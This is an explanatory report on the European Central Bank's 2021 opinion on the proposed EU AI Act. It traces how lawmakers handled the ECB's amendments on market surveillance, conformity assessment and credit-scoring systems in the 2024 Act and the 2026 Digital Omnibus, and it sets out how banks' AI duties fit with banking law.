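# The European Central Bank's 2021 opinion on the proposed EU AI Act

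## What the ECB was asked, and how to tell whether its advice was followed

On 29 December 2021 the European Central Bank (ECB) adopted an opinion on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The opinion covers AI systems that score people for credit, the fit between the Act and existing banking law, and the ECB's own position under the Act. The ECB attached seven proposed amendments to the draft. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026.

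### Why lawmakers consult a central bank

The ECB has two roles. As the central bank of the euro area it conducts monetary policy and promotes the smooth operation of payment systems. It is also a banking supervisor. A Council regulation of 2013, known as the SSM Regulation, gave it the task of prudential supervision, which means checking whether a bank is safe and sound, as distinct from whether it treats its customers fairly. The ECB supervises the most significant banks directly, while national authorities deal with most of the smaller ones. (The EU legal term for a bank is "credit institution".)

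Under Article 127(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU institutions must consult the ECB on any proposed EU act in its fields of competence. Article 282(5) contains a similar duty. The ECB may also give opinions on its own initiative, as it did in an anti-money-laundering opinion that appears with the AI opinion in its February 2022 list of decisions (ECB, 2022). The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 29 December 2021* (2021) rests on both Treaty articles because the draft Act contained provisions that affected the ECB's supervisory tasks. Under Article 288 of the Treaty, opinions have no binding force, so Parliament and Council were free to reject all of the ECB's advice.

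The consultation was routine. The Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Central Bank by the Council* (2021), a one-page notice of 27 October, gave national delegations until 14:00 on 3 November to comment, and silence counted as consent. The ECB received the request on the day of the deadline. The notice identifies the draft law but contains no particular question, so the ECB appears to have chosen which subjects to address.

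### What the Commission had proposed for banks

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) bases the duties attached to an AI system on the risk its use creates. It would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems could enter the market if they met detailed requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Other systems would face few duties beyond transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

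Whether a system is labelled "high-risk" therefore matters a great deal. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. It proposed fines for breaching the data rules of up to €30 million or, for companies, 6% of worldwide turnover if that was higher.

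Most of these duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements. The party that uses the system, which the Commission called the "user" and the final Act calls the "deployer", has lighter duties.

The proposal touched banks in four places:

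- **Credit scoring.** Annex III is the list of stand-alone high-risk uses. Its point 5(b) covered AI systems for judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except those that micro and small enterprises put into service for their own use.
- **Duties folded into banking law.** Article 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) already obliges banks to have sound internal governance. A bank that complied with it would count as having the quality management system that the Commission demanded of providers, and as having met the user's duty to monitor a system in operation. Risk management, technical documentation and logs would become part of the bank's existing CRD procedures and files.
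- **Conformity assessment.** For credit-scoring systems that banks provide, the Commission placed this check inside the supervisory review (SREP), the regular examination of a bank's risks and governance by its prudential supervisor under Articles 97 to 101 of the CRD.
- **Enforcement.** Article 63(4) made a financial institution's supervisor the market surveillance authority for its AI systems, that is, the authority that enforces the Act against providers and users. In recital 80, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, the Commission named the ECB, "where applicable", among the supervisors that should take on this work.

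The draft could thus be read as giving the ECB a new task. It could also have made the ECB subject to regulation, because the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU bodies, would oversee any EU institution that develops or uses AI and could fine it. The ECB was therefore advising on its own powers and obligations, and it had an interest in what the Treaty was taken to allow, however sound its legal reasoning may be.

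### The calendar

European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, gives the dates of the main legislative stages from 2022 to 2024. Together with the official documents they produce this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission presents the proposal, COM(2021) 206 |
| 3 November 2021 | ECB receives the Council's request |
| 29 November 2021 | Council Presidency circulates a compromise text |
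| 29 December 2021 | ECB adopts its opinion, CON/2021/40 |
| 11 March 2022 | The opinion appears in the Official Journal |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach an informal agreement |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force from 1 August |
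| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act |
| 13 March 2026 | ECB adopts a second opinion, CON/2026/10 |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force from 27 July |

The 2021 opinion came early enough to influence the Act. The Council settled its position nearly a year after the opinion, and Parliament nearly eighteen months after it. But redrafting had already begun. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), a compromise text from the member state then chairing the Council, predates the opinion by a month.

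The ECB had far less time in 2026. It issued its *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) on its own initiative, almost four months after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March, thirteen days after the opinion. By 13 May the Council's representative had committed in writing to approving Parliament's position, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). That resolution dates the ECB's opinion to 15 April 2026, the day it was published, but both dates refer to the same opinion.

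The second opinion, like the first, is not binding, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is. Among other things, it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The opinion and its seven amendments

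The body of the 2021 opinion has three parts. In the first, general observations, the ECB welcomes the Act's aims, asks for guidance on what the Act means for banks' internal governance, requests clearer rules on outsourcing, and invites lawmakers to consider creating an independent EU authority for AI in the future. The second covers the ECB's own role in market surveillance and conformity assessment, its status as a "competent authority", and its independence when it uses AI in its own work. The third covers classification, mainly which credit-scoring methods should be classified as high-risk and from when.

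The ECB's proposed wording is in a separate annex, the technical working document, which exists only in English. It has two columns, with the Commission's text on the left and the ECB's version on the right, and a short explanation under each amendment.

| No. | Provision of the proposal | Change the ECB sought |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recital 80 | Replace the ECB's name with a reference to competent authorities under the CRD, exclude market surveillance, and move only "certain aspects" of conformity assessment into banking supervision |
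| 2 | Recital 84 | State that the EDPS's powers leave the ECB's independence intact |
| 3 | Article 19(2) | Delete the paragraph placing conformity assessment in the supervisory review |
| 4 | Article 41(2) | Have the Commission consult banking supervisors on common specifications that affect banks |
| 5 | Article 43(2) | Limit the supervisor to a later check of the bank's own assessment, on prudential matters only |
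| 6 | Article 63(4) | Leave it to lawmakers to name the market surveillance authority |
| 7 | Annex III, point 5(b) | Delay high-risk status until common specifications exist, and exempt some simple scoring models |

The common specifications in amendments 4 and 7 are technical rules that the Commission may adopt. A system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

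The ECB's annex marks insertions in bold and deletions with strikethrough. Plain-text copies often lose the strikethrough, so deleted words look as if the ECB had kept them. In amendment 3, the worst affected, the two columns become practically identical, and only the explanation that Article 19(2) "should be removed" shows that the ECB wanted to delete the whole paragraph. In amendment 1, the missing strikethrough produces the phrase "including for excluding market surveillance activities", which makes sense only without the Commission's words that the ECB had struck out.

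The ECB also headed amendment 6 "Article 64(4)" by mistake. The text below the heading is that of Article 63(4), the number the ECB cites in the body of the opinion. Article 64(4) of the proposal covers the lists that member states must publish of their bodies for protecting fundamental rights.

The ECB drafted no amendments for several of its requests, so a tally of its seven amendments would miss them. They include requests on outsourcing, a future EU authority for AI, and data requirements that the ECB considered too vague. The ECB also found a gap in the enforcement powers but offered no wording to close it. An order to recall or withdraw a product may not stop a bank from running a system it built for its own use.

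### Telling adoption from influence

To tell whether lawmakers followed the ECB's advice, start with the individual requests, because a single amendment often contains more than one. Amendment 7 contains both a delay and an exemption, and lawmakers could grant either without the other. Amendment 1 contains three separate changes.

The next step is to compare the Commission's proposal, the ECB's wording and the Act of 2024. Article numbers can mislead, because Parliament and Council renumbered the law. The rules on market surveillance of banks moved from Article 63 to Article 74, and the duties of users from Article 29 to Article 26. For requests that the ECB made or repeated in 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 also needs checking. If the ECB repeats a request after the Act is in force, it evidently does not think lawmakers have met it.

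The comparison can end in one of three results:

- **Adopted in its words:** the Act contains the ECB's wording, give or take editorial changes.
- **Adopted in substance:** the wording differs, but the legal effect is the one the ECB wanted.
- **Not adopted:** the Act has neither the wording nor the effect.

In amendment 1, the ECB wanted recital 80 to refer to "competent authorities as defined in" the CRD. The later recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* contains that exact phrase, but a longer list of EU financial laws follows it. The shared phrase alone therefore doesn't show whether the recital does what the ECB asked.

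Even if the final Act matches the ECB's advice exactly, that does not show that the advice caused the change. If the new wording was already in the Presidency's text of 29 November 2021, it cannot be a response to an opinion that the ECB adopted a month later. If others were pressing for the same change, it is uncertain how much the ECB contributed. For example, the ECB was uneasy about the broad definition of an AI system, but the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions to its 2020 public consultation and reported that most stakeholders also wanted a narrow, clear and precise definition.

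Official references to the opinion show only that the ECB was consulted. Amendment 1 in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the set of changes that Parliament adopted in June 2023, adds the line "Having regard to the opinion of the European Central Bank" to the preamble. Amendment 2 does the same for a joint opinion of the EU's data protection authorities. The ECB line remains in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, next to matching lines for the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. Under Article 296 of the Treaty, EU laws must refer to the opinions that the Treaties require, so lawmakers include the line whether or not they took any of the advice.

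A negotiating document in which Parliament or the Council credits the ECB with a change would be better evidence of influence. Without such a document, influence would be likely, though not certain, if a distinctive phrase appeared first in the ECB's annex and later in the Act.

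## Which authority supervises a bank's AI system

The Commission's proposal was inconsistent about whether the ECB would be responsible for market surveillance. Its definitions gave the job to national authorities, but Article 63(4) and recital 80 implied that the ECB would do it. In most of its requests about supervision, the ECB was trying to remove this inconsistency.

### Why the ECB said it could not enforce the Act

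The ECB began with Article 127(6) of the Treaty, which allows the Council, acting unanimously, to give the ECB specific tasks relating to the prudential supervision of banks and other financial institutions, except insurers. The SSM Regulation uses that power to make the ECB exclusively competent, for prudential purposes, to ensure that the banks it supervises have robust risk management and internal controls. Technology risks fall within this task only because they can threaten the soundness of a bank or the stability of the financial system.

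The AI Act takes its market surveillance system from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking that products on the market comply with EU rules. That law protects health, safety, consumers and other public interests. The ECB reasoned that enforcing the AI Act would therefore mean protecting individuals from abusive AI systems, while the recitals of the SSM Regulation leave consumer protection to national authorities. It concluded that it could not be a market surveillance authority and asked lawmakers to make this unambiguous.

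The proposal's definitions supported the ECB's position. Article 3(26) described the market surveillance authority as a "national authority", and under Regulation 2019/1020 a member state designates it. A procedural argument that the ECB did not make also supports its position. Parliament and Council adopted the AI Act jointly under Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty, whereas only the Council, acting unanimously, can give the ECB supervisory tasks under Article 127(6).

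The legal argument is strong, but the two kinds of supervision overlap in practice. A credit model trained on poor data can lead a bank to discriminate against applicants and to misjudge its own losses. In its second opinion, the ECB acknowledged that it and the market surveillance authorities both supervise governance requirements and the associated risks, "albeit from different perspectives". Both may therefore examine the same model for different reasons.

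### A redraft that excluded too much

Amendment 1 does not quite match the ECB's reasoning. The redrafted recital 80 excludes market surveillance from the work of all competent authorities under the CRD. Read literally, this exclusion applies to national banking supervisors as well as the ECB.

In paragraph 2.1.7 of the opinion, the ECB accepted that some member states might give market surveillance to their national banking supervisors, where national law allows. It listed the advantages as coherent and cost-effective supervision by authorities that already know how to investigate banks. The ECB repeated the point in its explanation of amendment 6.

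The two positions are compatible if the redraft only removes an EU-level recommendation and lets each member state choose, but the ECB did not say so in the recital. Amendment 6 also leaves the choice of authority open, with a bracketed note asking the "Union legislator to identify" it. The ECB thus objected clearly to its own designation without giving lawmakers a complete alternative.

### What Parliament and Council decided

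Under Article 74(6) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 74*, the market surveillance authority for financial institutions is the "relevant national authority" responsible for their financial supervision. The corresponding provision in the Commission's proposal, Article 63(4), did not include the word "national". Adding it gave the ECB the effect it wanted from amendment 6, but not the express statement that the ECB has no market surveillance tasks.

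Article 74(6) is also narrower than the proposal in two ways, covering only high-risk systems and only those directly connected with the provision of financial services. A bank's credit-scoring system meets both conditions. Its software for ranking job applicants may be high-risk but is not directly connected with a financial service, so another authority may be responsible for it.

Article 74(7) lets a member state choose a different authority "in appropriate circumstances" if it ensures coordination. Under the same paragraph, national market surveillance authorities that supervise banks within the Single Supervisory Mechanism (the banking supervision system made up of the ECB and national supervisors) should report to the ECB anything of potential interest for its prudential work. The ECB had not requested this role in 2021.

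Recital 80 became recital 158. The near-final version in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a copy circulated by an Austrian law firm, shows what happened to each part of amendment 1:

- **The ECB's name.** It no longer appears among the authorities to be designated. The general reference to competent authorities replaces it, so lawmakers adopted this part almost word for word.
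- **Market surveillance.** The recital has "including for market surveillance activities" where the ECB wanted "excluding". Lawmakers rejected the wording, but the phrase "within their respective competences" and the word "national" in Article 74(6) keep the ECB out.
- **Conformity assessment.** The recital no longer mentions moving any of this check into banking supervision, not even the "certain aspects" that the ECB would have accepted.

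There is fairly good evidence that the ECB influenced these changes. Mazzini and Bagni (2023), in *Considerations on the regulation of AI systems in the financial sector*, trace them to the Council's negotiating position of December 2022. Mazzini worked on the AI Act at the Commission, though the article gives both writers' personal views. They write that the Council reworked the provisions "also in the light of the feedback" from stakeholders and institutions. They identify only two authorities that commented explicitly on the proposal, the ECB and the EU's insurance authority. The insurance authority was concerned with insurance, so the ECB is the most likely source of the changes to its own role. However, the article cites no Council document crediting the ECB, and banking associations had also asked for clarity about supervisors' responsibilities.

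### A check before use, inside a review that comes after

The proposal's rules on conformity assessment also contradicted each other. The first sentence of Article 43(2) required providers of credit-scoring systems to check their own compliance through internal control, without an outside body, before putting the system into service. But the second sentence, like Article 19(2), made the assessment of a bank's system part of the supervisory review and evaluation process (SREP).

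If the assessment had to take place during that periodic review, a bank might have had to wait for its supervisor before using a new model, or use the model before the assessment was complete. The proposal did not explain how the two procedures would fit together.

The ECB also objected to the task itself, because it considered several elements of the assessment to be largely technical checks to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which might fall outside its mandate.

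As a compromise, the opinion proposed deleting Article 19(2) of the draft Act (amendment 3) and having the bank carry out the internal control itself (amendment 5). The supervisor would verify it afterwards in the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), "but only to the extent that prudential risks and related requirements are concerned". Lawmakers could assign the remaining questions to other authorities.

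The final Act has no counterpart to the proposal's Article 19(2), and its Article 43(2) keeps only the rule on internal control. It therefore adopts the substance of the ECB's amendment 3. It omits the later prudential check in amendment 5 but achieves that amendment's main purpose, which was to keep the ECB from having to certify AI systems. According to Mazzini and Bagni, the Council deleted both passages on the SREP, while Parliament kept the reference to banking law in Article 43(2). The final Act follows the Council's version.

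Under Recital 158, national authorities may integrate their market surveillance, carried out after a system is in use, into their existing banking supervision procedures. These could include the SREP, but the task remains market surveillance by a national authority.

In 2021 the ECB was prepared to verify the prudential part of a bank's conformity assessment, but in 2026 it described conformity assessments, the identification of breaches and enforcement as tasks for market surveillance authorities, outside its mandate. This is slightly inaccurate for credit scoring, because under Article 43(2) the bank carries out the assessment itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI rewrote Article 43(3), on AI in regulated products, but did not change Article 43(2).

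### Stopping a system that a bank built for itself

Product law assumes that a seller supplies a product to a customer, and it lets an authority order the seller to withdraw the product from sale or recall it from customers. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own staff to use has not supplied it to anyone else. The ECB therefore asked lawmakers to specify which powers apply to such systems.

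The proposal defined a recall as a measure to return a system to its provider, which achieves nothing when the provider is also the user. In the final Act, Article 3(16) extends the term to taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Article 79(5) also lets an authority prohibit or restrict putting a system into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use.

This largely meets the request, but the definition of a recall still refers to a system "made available to deployers", and a bank might argue that it never made its internal system available to anyone. That reading would defeat the purpose of the broader definition. The ECB did not raise the issue again in 2026.

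### The ECB as a user of AI

The European Data Protection Supervisor would supervise the ECB's use of AI, while national authorities could supervise its use by the national central banks. Article 130 of the Treaty protects the independence of the ECB and the national central banks when they carry out their Treaty tasks.

The ECB accepted that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) could supervise the governance of an AI system and the controls over it, and did not ask for an exemption. It cited the Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Commission v European Central Bank*, under which the ECB's independence does not free it from every rule of EU law. However, it was concerned that such supervision might interfere with, for example, the use of AI in setting monetary policy. Amendment 2 would have added to recital 84 that the EDPS's powers were "without prejudice to the independence of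 the European Central Bank".

The sentence the ECB requested does not appear in the recital on EDPS fines in Schönherr's copy of the near-final text. But recital 79, which became recital 156, gives the ECB the substance of its request through a more general safeguard. Under that recital, market surveillance should not affect supervised bodies' ability to carry out their tasks independently where EU law requires such independence.

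The safeguard is only a recital, which helps to interpret the law but cannot override an article. Article 74(9) makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, except for the Court of Justice acting in its judicial capacity. The adopted sentence concerns market surveillance, whereas the ECB had placed its sentence directly after the EDPS's power to impose fines. The adopted sentence also follows a passage on EU institutions, so it is less certain to apply to national central banks, although the ECB's own amendment did not mention them either.

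### The AI Office is not the authority the ECB had in mind

The ECB suggested that an independent EU authority ensure the Act is applied uniformly in matters of health, safety and fundamental rights, which the ECB considered outside its own competence.

Lawmakers did not adopt the ECB's suggestion of an independent EU agency for AI, which it had only asked them to consider. The EU now has an AI Office, but it is part of the Commission, and its main task under the 2024 Act was to supervise general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie products such as chatbots. National authorities kept most of the supervision of high-risk systems.

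The Digital Omnibus, through the new Article 75(1), made the Office exclusively competent for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. The Office is also exclusively competent for AI systems that form part of a designated very large online platform or search engine.

There is an exception for banks. The first of these powers does not cover systems provided by financial institutions "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". Since Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems directly connected with financial services, the result depends on who developed what:

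| AI system | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring that a bank builds on another company's general-purpose model | National authority | National authority |
| Credit scoring that a bank builds on its own group's general-purpose model | National authority, because of the exception | National authority |
| A customer chatbot, not high-risk, that a bank builds on its own group's model | AI Office | AI Office |
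| Credit scoring bought from the company that developed the underlying model | AI Office | National authority |

The last row may matter most to banks that buy their technology. The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. A bank and its supplier can therefore answer to different authorities for the same system. The exception does not apply to the Office's power over very large online platforms, so a bank's system integrated into such a platform could come under the Office's supervision.

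The exception evidently came from the Council's negotiations. Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* describes a broader version, which excluded high-risk systems in Annexes I and III as well as systems provided by financial institutions. The final text excludes only some Annex III uses and ties the exception for financial institutions to Article 74(6).

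The ECB probably had no part in this. None of its five amendments of 2026 concerned the AI Office. The third draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also probably came before the Council's *Cover note* (2026), which passed the ECB's opinion to delegations on 17 March. The draft has the lower document number, 6963/26 compared with 7384/26.

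Banks plainly count as financial institutions under the AI Act, but it may be less clear whether other lenders do. In comments on the preceding draft, collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked for a separate definition of "financial institution" for the Act, perhaps as a list of laws. Mazzini and Bagni had pointed out in 2023 that EU law contains several definitions of the term but no uniform one. The Digital Omnibus added definitions of small and mid-sized companies but did not define a financial institution.

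### Which authorities member states have chosen

The responsible authority can differ from country to country because Article 74(7) allows exceptions. Lists of "main" AI authorities are a poor guide to which authority is responsible for a bank's AI system. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) explains that a member state with several market surveillance authorities must appoint one as its single point of contact. That authority need not be the one that supervises banks.

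The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 made the national cybersecurity agency the main market surveillance authority. But Article 20 of that law preserves the role of the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator Consob and the insurance regulator IVASS under Article 74(6) of the AI Act. The Bank of Italy is the relevant authority for credit scoring by banks.

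It is less clear which authority would supervise banks' AI systems in Spain. According to CMS, a draft bill would make the Spanish AI supervisory agency, AESIA, responsible for the high-risk uses in points 1 to 5 of Annex III, which include credit scoring (point 5(b)). Unless the bill has a separate rule for banks, which CMS's short summary may omit, Spain would be using its freedom under Article 74(7) to choose an authority other than the banking supervisor.

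The Treaty also requires national authorities to consult the ECB on draft laws in its fields of competence, within limits set by the Council. No ECB opinion on the Italian law or the Spanish bill is easy to find, though one may exist. Such an opinion could show whether the ECB is content for a national central bank to do the work that the ECB itself declined.

### The ECB can receive information but not send it

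By 2026 the ECB's main concern had shifted from the risk of becoming a market surveillance authority to how it would cooperate with the existing ones. Those authorities send it information under Article 74(7), but the ECB said it had no legal basis for sending any back. Strict secrecy rules allow it to share confidential supervisory information only where EU law explicitly permits. It found no such permission in Article 74, and Article 78, on confidentiality, does not list the ECB among the authorities that may exchange information.

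Under the AI Act, compliance with certain banking rules counts as compliance with some of the Act's own duties. If the ECB finds serious weaknesses in how a bank governs its credit model, it can act on the prudential risk but cannot enforce the Act. The national authority that can enforce it may not learn of the finding, and would then have to investigate again and ask the bank for the same documents.

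The ECB proposed to rewrite the second part of Article 74(7). Its amendment 3 of 2026 would have made these changes:

- Market surveillance authorities "shall" report relevant information, instead of "should", a weak word for an article of law.
- They would report to national banking supervisors as well as to the ECB.
- The ECB and national banking supervisors could share confidential information with market surveillance authorities where it was relevant to their work under the Act.

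In the body of the opinion, the ECB also wanted the duty to report to cover market surveillance authorities that are not banking supervisors. The current wording covers authorities "participating in the Single Supervisory Mechanism", which excludes a general AI agency. If a member state makes such an agency responsible for banks' AI systems, it is also unclear whether the ECB would receive the information.

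The Digital Omnibus did not supply the missing legal basis. The European Parliament and Council left Articles 74 and 78 unchanged. They added a duty to exchange information in Article 77(1b), but it applies between market surveillance authorities and national bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the ECB is not one of those bodies. Under Article 74(10), which was already in the Act, member states are to facilitate coordination with other "national" authorities, but this is not the explicit permission the ECB says it needs.

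Lawmakers also declined a more general safeguard that the ECB proposed in 2026. Its amendment 1 would have added an Article 2(13) stating that the AI Act does not affect the powers of banking supervisors, including the ECB. The ECB feared that the Act's overlap with banking rules might lead banks to think the ECB was applying the Act. Article 2(13) of the amended Act instead deals with overlaps between the Act and EU product-safety laws.

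The opinion's late date may help explain the outcome. The ECB conceded that even with a legal basis for sharing information, prudential and market surveillance authorities could give a bank conflicting guidance on closely linked models, because they would probably assess the models at different times.

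## Meeting the AI Act and banking rules at the same time

Under the Commission's proposal, a bank's compliance with Article 74 of the CRD would count towards the Act's quality management duty for providers and its monitoring duty for users. The ECB welcomed this as a way to avoid overlapping rules. Parliament and Council kept the idea but changed its scope.

Lawmakers extended the regime for banks to more firms but reduced what it covers. In Recital 158 of the AI Act, they explain that insurers and other financial institutions with their own governance rules should have the same regime, to ensure equal treatment in the sector. They describe the exceptions for banks as "limited derogations".

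### What banking rules cover

The table follows the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated version of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | Duty | Effect of banking rules | What the bank must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17(4) | Provider's quality management system | Following governance rules counts as compliance | Set up risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting; take harmonised standards into account |
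| Article 18(3) | Provider's technical documentation | The bank keeps it with its financial services records | Write it and keep it up to date |
| Article 19(2) | Provider's logs | The bank keeps them with the same records | Build a system that records events automatically |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer's monitoring | Following governance rules counts as compliance | Probably report risks and serious incidents, and suspend a risky system |
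| Article 26(6) | Deployer's logs | The bank keeps them with the same records | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months |
| Article 72(4) | Provider's monitoring after release | The bank may build it into existing systems and plans | Include the required elements and give equivalent protection |

Only Articles 17(4) and 26(5) let banking rules replace a duty under the Act. Under the provisions on documentation and logs, a bank doesn't need a second filing system, but it still has to produce the records.

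Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system, from testing procedures to an accountability framework for management. Under the Commission's proposal, banks could have met all of these requirements by complying with banking rules. The final text excludes three elements from this exemption: risk management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. Other articles give banks weaker relief for these. Article 9(10) lets them combine AI risk management with their existing procedures. Article 73(9) limits incident reports to breaches of fundamental rights obligations, but only for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under EU law, and it does not specify which banking duties qualify.

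A quality management system also consists only of procedures. A bank can have sound procedures for handling data and still train a model on records that underrepresent some applicants. Following banking rules can satisfy Article 17's requirements for procedures, but not Article 10's requirements for the data themselves.

Article 26(5) is ambiguous about which duties a bank fulfils by complying with banking rules. Its first subparagraph contains duties to monitor the system, to report risks and serious incidents, and to suspend a system that presents a risk. Compliance with banking rules fulfils "the monitoring obligation", which most naturally means monitoring alone. Recital 158 supports this reading, because it also mentions only monitoring. A bank that finds its system discriminating against applicants should therefore assume it must stop using the system and notify the authority.

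### Building a scoring system and buying one

Suppose a bank wants a new machine-learning system to score applicants for consumer loans, and starts using it after 2 December 2027, when the main duties for such systems begin to apply. (The Act covers a system already in service on that date only once its design changes significantly.)

If the bank builds the system for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. If it buys a finished system, the supplier is normally the provider and the bank is only the deployer.

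| Duty | Bank builds | Bank buys |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Bank, with banking rules covering most of it | Supplier, in full unless it is itself a regulated financial institution |
| Quality of training data | Bank, with no exception for banks | Supplier; the bank is responsible for input data it controls |
| Conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | Bank | Supplier |
| Human oversight | Bank designs it and provides the staff | Supplier designs it, bank provides the staff |
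| Monitoring in use | Bank, through banking rules | Bank, through banking rules |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Bank | Bank, which may in similar cases use an assessment by the supplier |
| Telling applicants about the system | Bank | Bank |

Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override its output. Article 26 requires the bank to choose people with the competence, training and authority to do so. A loan officer's signature under each score is therefore not enough for human oversight. Governance rules may help the bank organise this work, but complying with them is not sufficient under the Act.

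Banks are not exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 either. Most private companies do not have to carry one out, but deployers of credit-scoring systems do. Before first use, the bank must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

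*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes this assessment somewhat easier. If a bank has already covered a point in its data protection impact assessment, it may now refer to that document or copy the relevant parts.

Under Article 25, a bank that buys a high-risk system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Retraining the model on its own customers' data could be a substantial modification if the supplier's conformity assessment did not foresee the change and the change affects compliance. A bank also becomes a provider if it takes a general-purpose system that is not high-risk and uses it to score applicants.

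The original supplier must then help the bank to comply. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The Omnibus also allows fines for breaches of this duty. But suppliers can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A bank that wants to adapt a general-purpose product should therefore check the supplier's terms first.

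### Outsourcing and stricter banking rules

A bank has fewer duties under the AI Act if it buys an AI system instead of developing one, but not under banking law. The ECB pointed out in 2021 that the outsourcing guidelines of the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules and guidance for banks, do not distinguish between a provider and a user of technology. A bank that outsources remains responsible for meeting its regulatory requirements and must identify, assess and reduce all the associated risks. Its prudential supervisor may therefore ask it about training data, even though the supplier is responsible for those data under the AI Act.

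The ECB asked lawmakers to clarify which requirements apply and which authorities are responsible when a bank outsources. Article 25 has general rules on dividing responsibility along the supply chain but none on outsourcing by banks, so lawmakers did not adopt the request.

This matters most for a bank that buys a finished product. The bank is entitled to instructions for use that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, when appropriate, its training data. If its supervisor expects more information, the bank has to obtain it through its contract. A bank that builds its own system from purchased components is better placed, because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on the information and technical access it needs from suppliers.

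The ECB also wanted the Act to leave intact any "more specific or stringent prudential obligations". Lawmakers added no general clause to that effect, although Article 26(3) preserves deployers' other legal duties in relation to human oversight and following the instructions for use. The ECB still gets most of what it wanted because, although compliance with banking rules can count as compliance with the AI Act, the Act has no rule for the reverse. A bank therefore cannot answer its prudential supervisor's objections by pointing to a successful conformity assessment.

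### Data "free of errors"

Article 10(3) of the Commission's proposal required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The ECB considered this too unclear for supervisors to know what to expect of banks. A lender's repayment records, for example, are bound to be incomplete because the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

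The final Article 10(3) is less strict. Data need only be "sufficiently" representative, and the provider must avoid errors and gaps "to the best extent possible", given what the system is for. A combination of data sets may meet the standard even if no single one does. This more flexible wording makes the duty achievable, but it does not specify how many gaps or errors supervisors should accept, although the ECB had asked for a more specific requirement.

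The new wording is weak evidence of the ECB's influence, because the ECB proposed no text of its own on this point and anyone who trains models on real records had reason to object to a demand for perfect data. The change also leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The ECB had warned against this because it feared that the standards bodies' broad mandate might weaken the Act's requirements.

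The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 10(3), but it made it easier to look for bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use the Act's exception for processing sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers, if such processing is strictly necessary and they apply the same safeguards. A bank that buys its scoring system may therefore be able to test the system for discrimination itself.

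### Guidance, and the EBA's comparison

In 2021 the ECB wrote that "further guidance is necessary" on what supervisors should expect of banks' internal governance. The Act lets a bank satisfy Article 17 by following banking rules, but it does not explain what the bank's governance must contain when the bank develops AI.

The EBA did some of the preparatory work by comparing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems with EU banking and payments law. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA letter outcome of EBA's AI Act mapping exercise* (2025) reports that the EBA sent the results to the Commission's departments for financial services and digital policy in a letter dated 21 November 2025, and published the letter on 17 December. In an annex, the EBA matched the requirements to related obligations in those laws, including requirements for which the Act gives financial firms no exception and no other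 way to use their existing compliance work.

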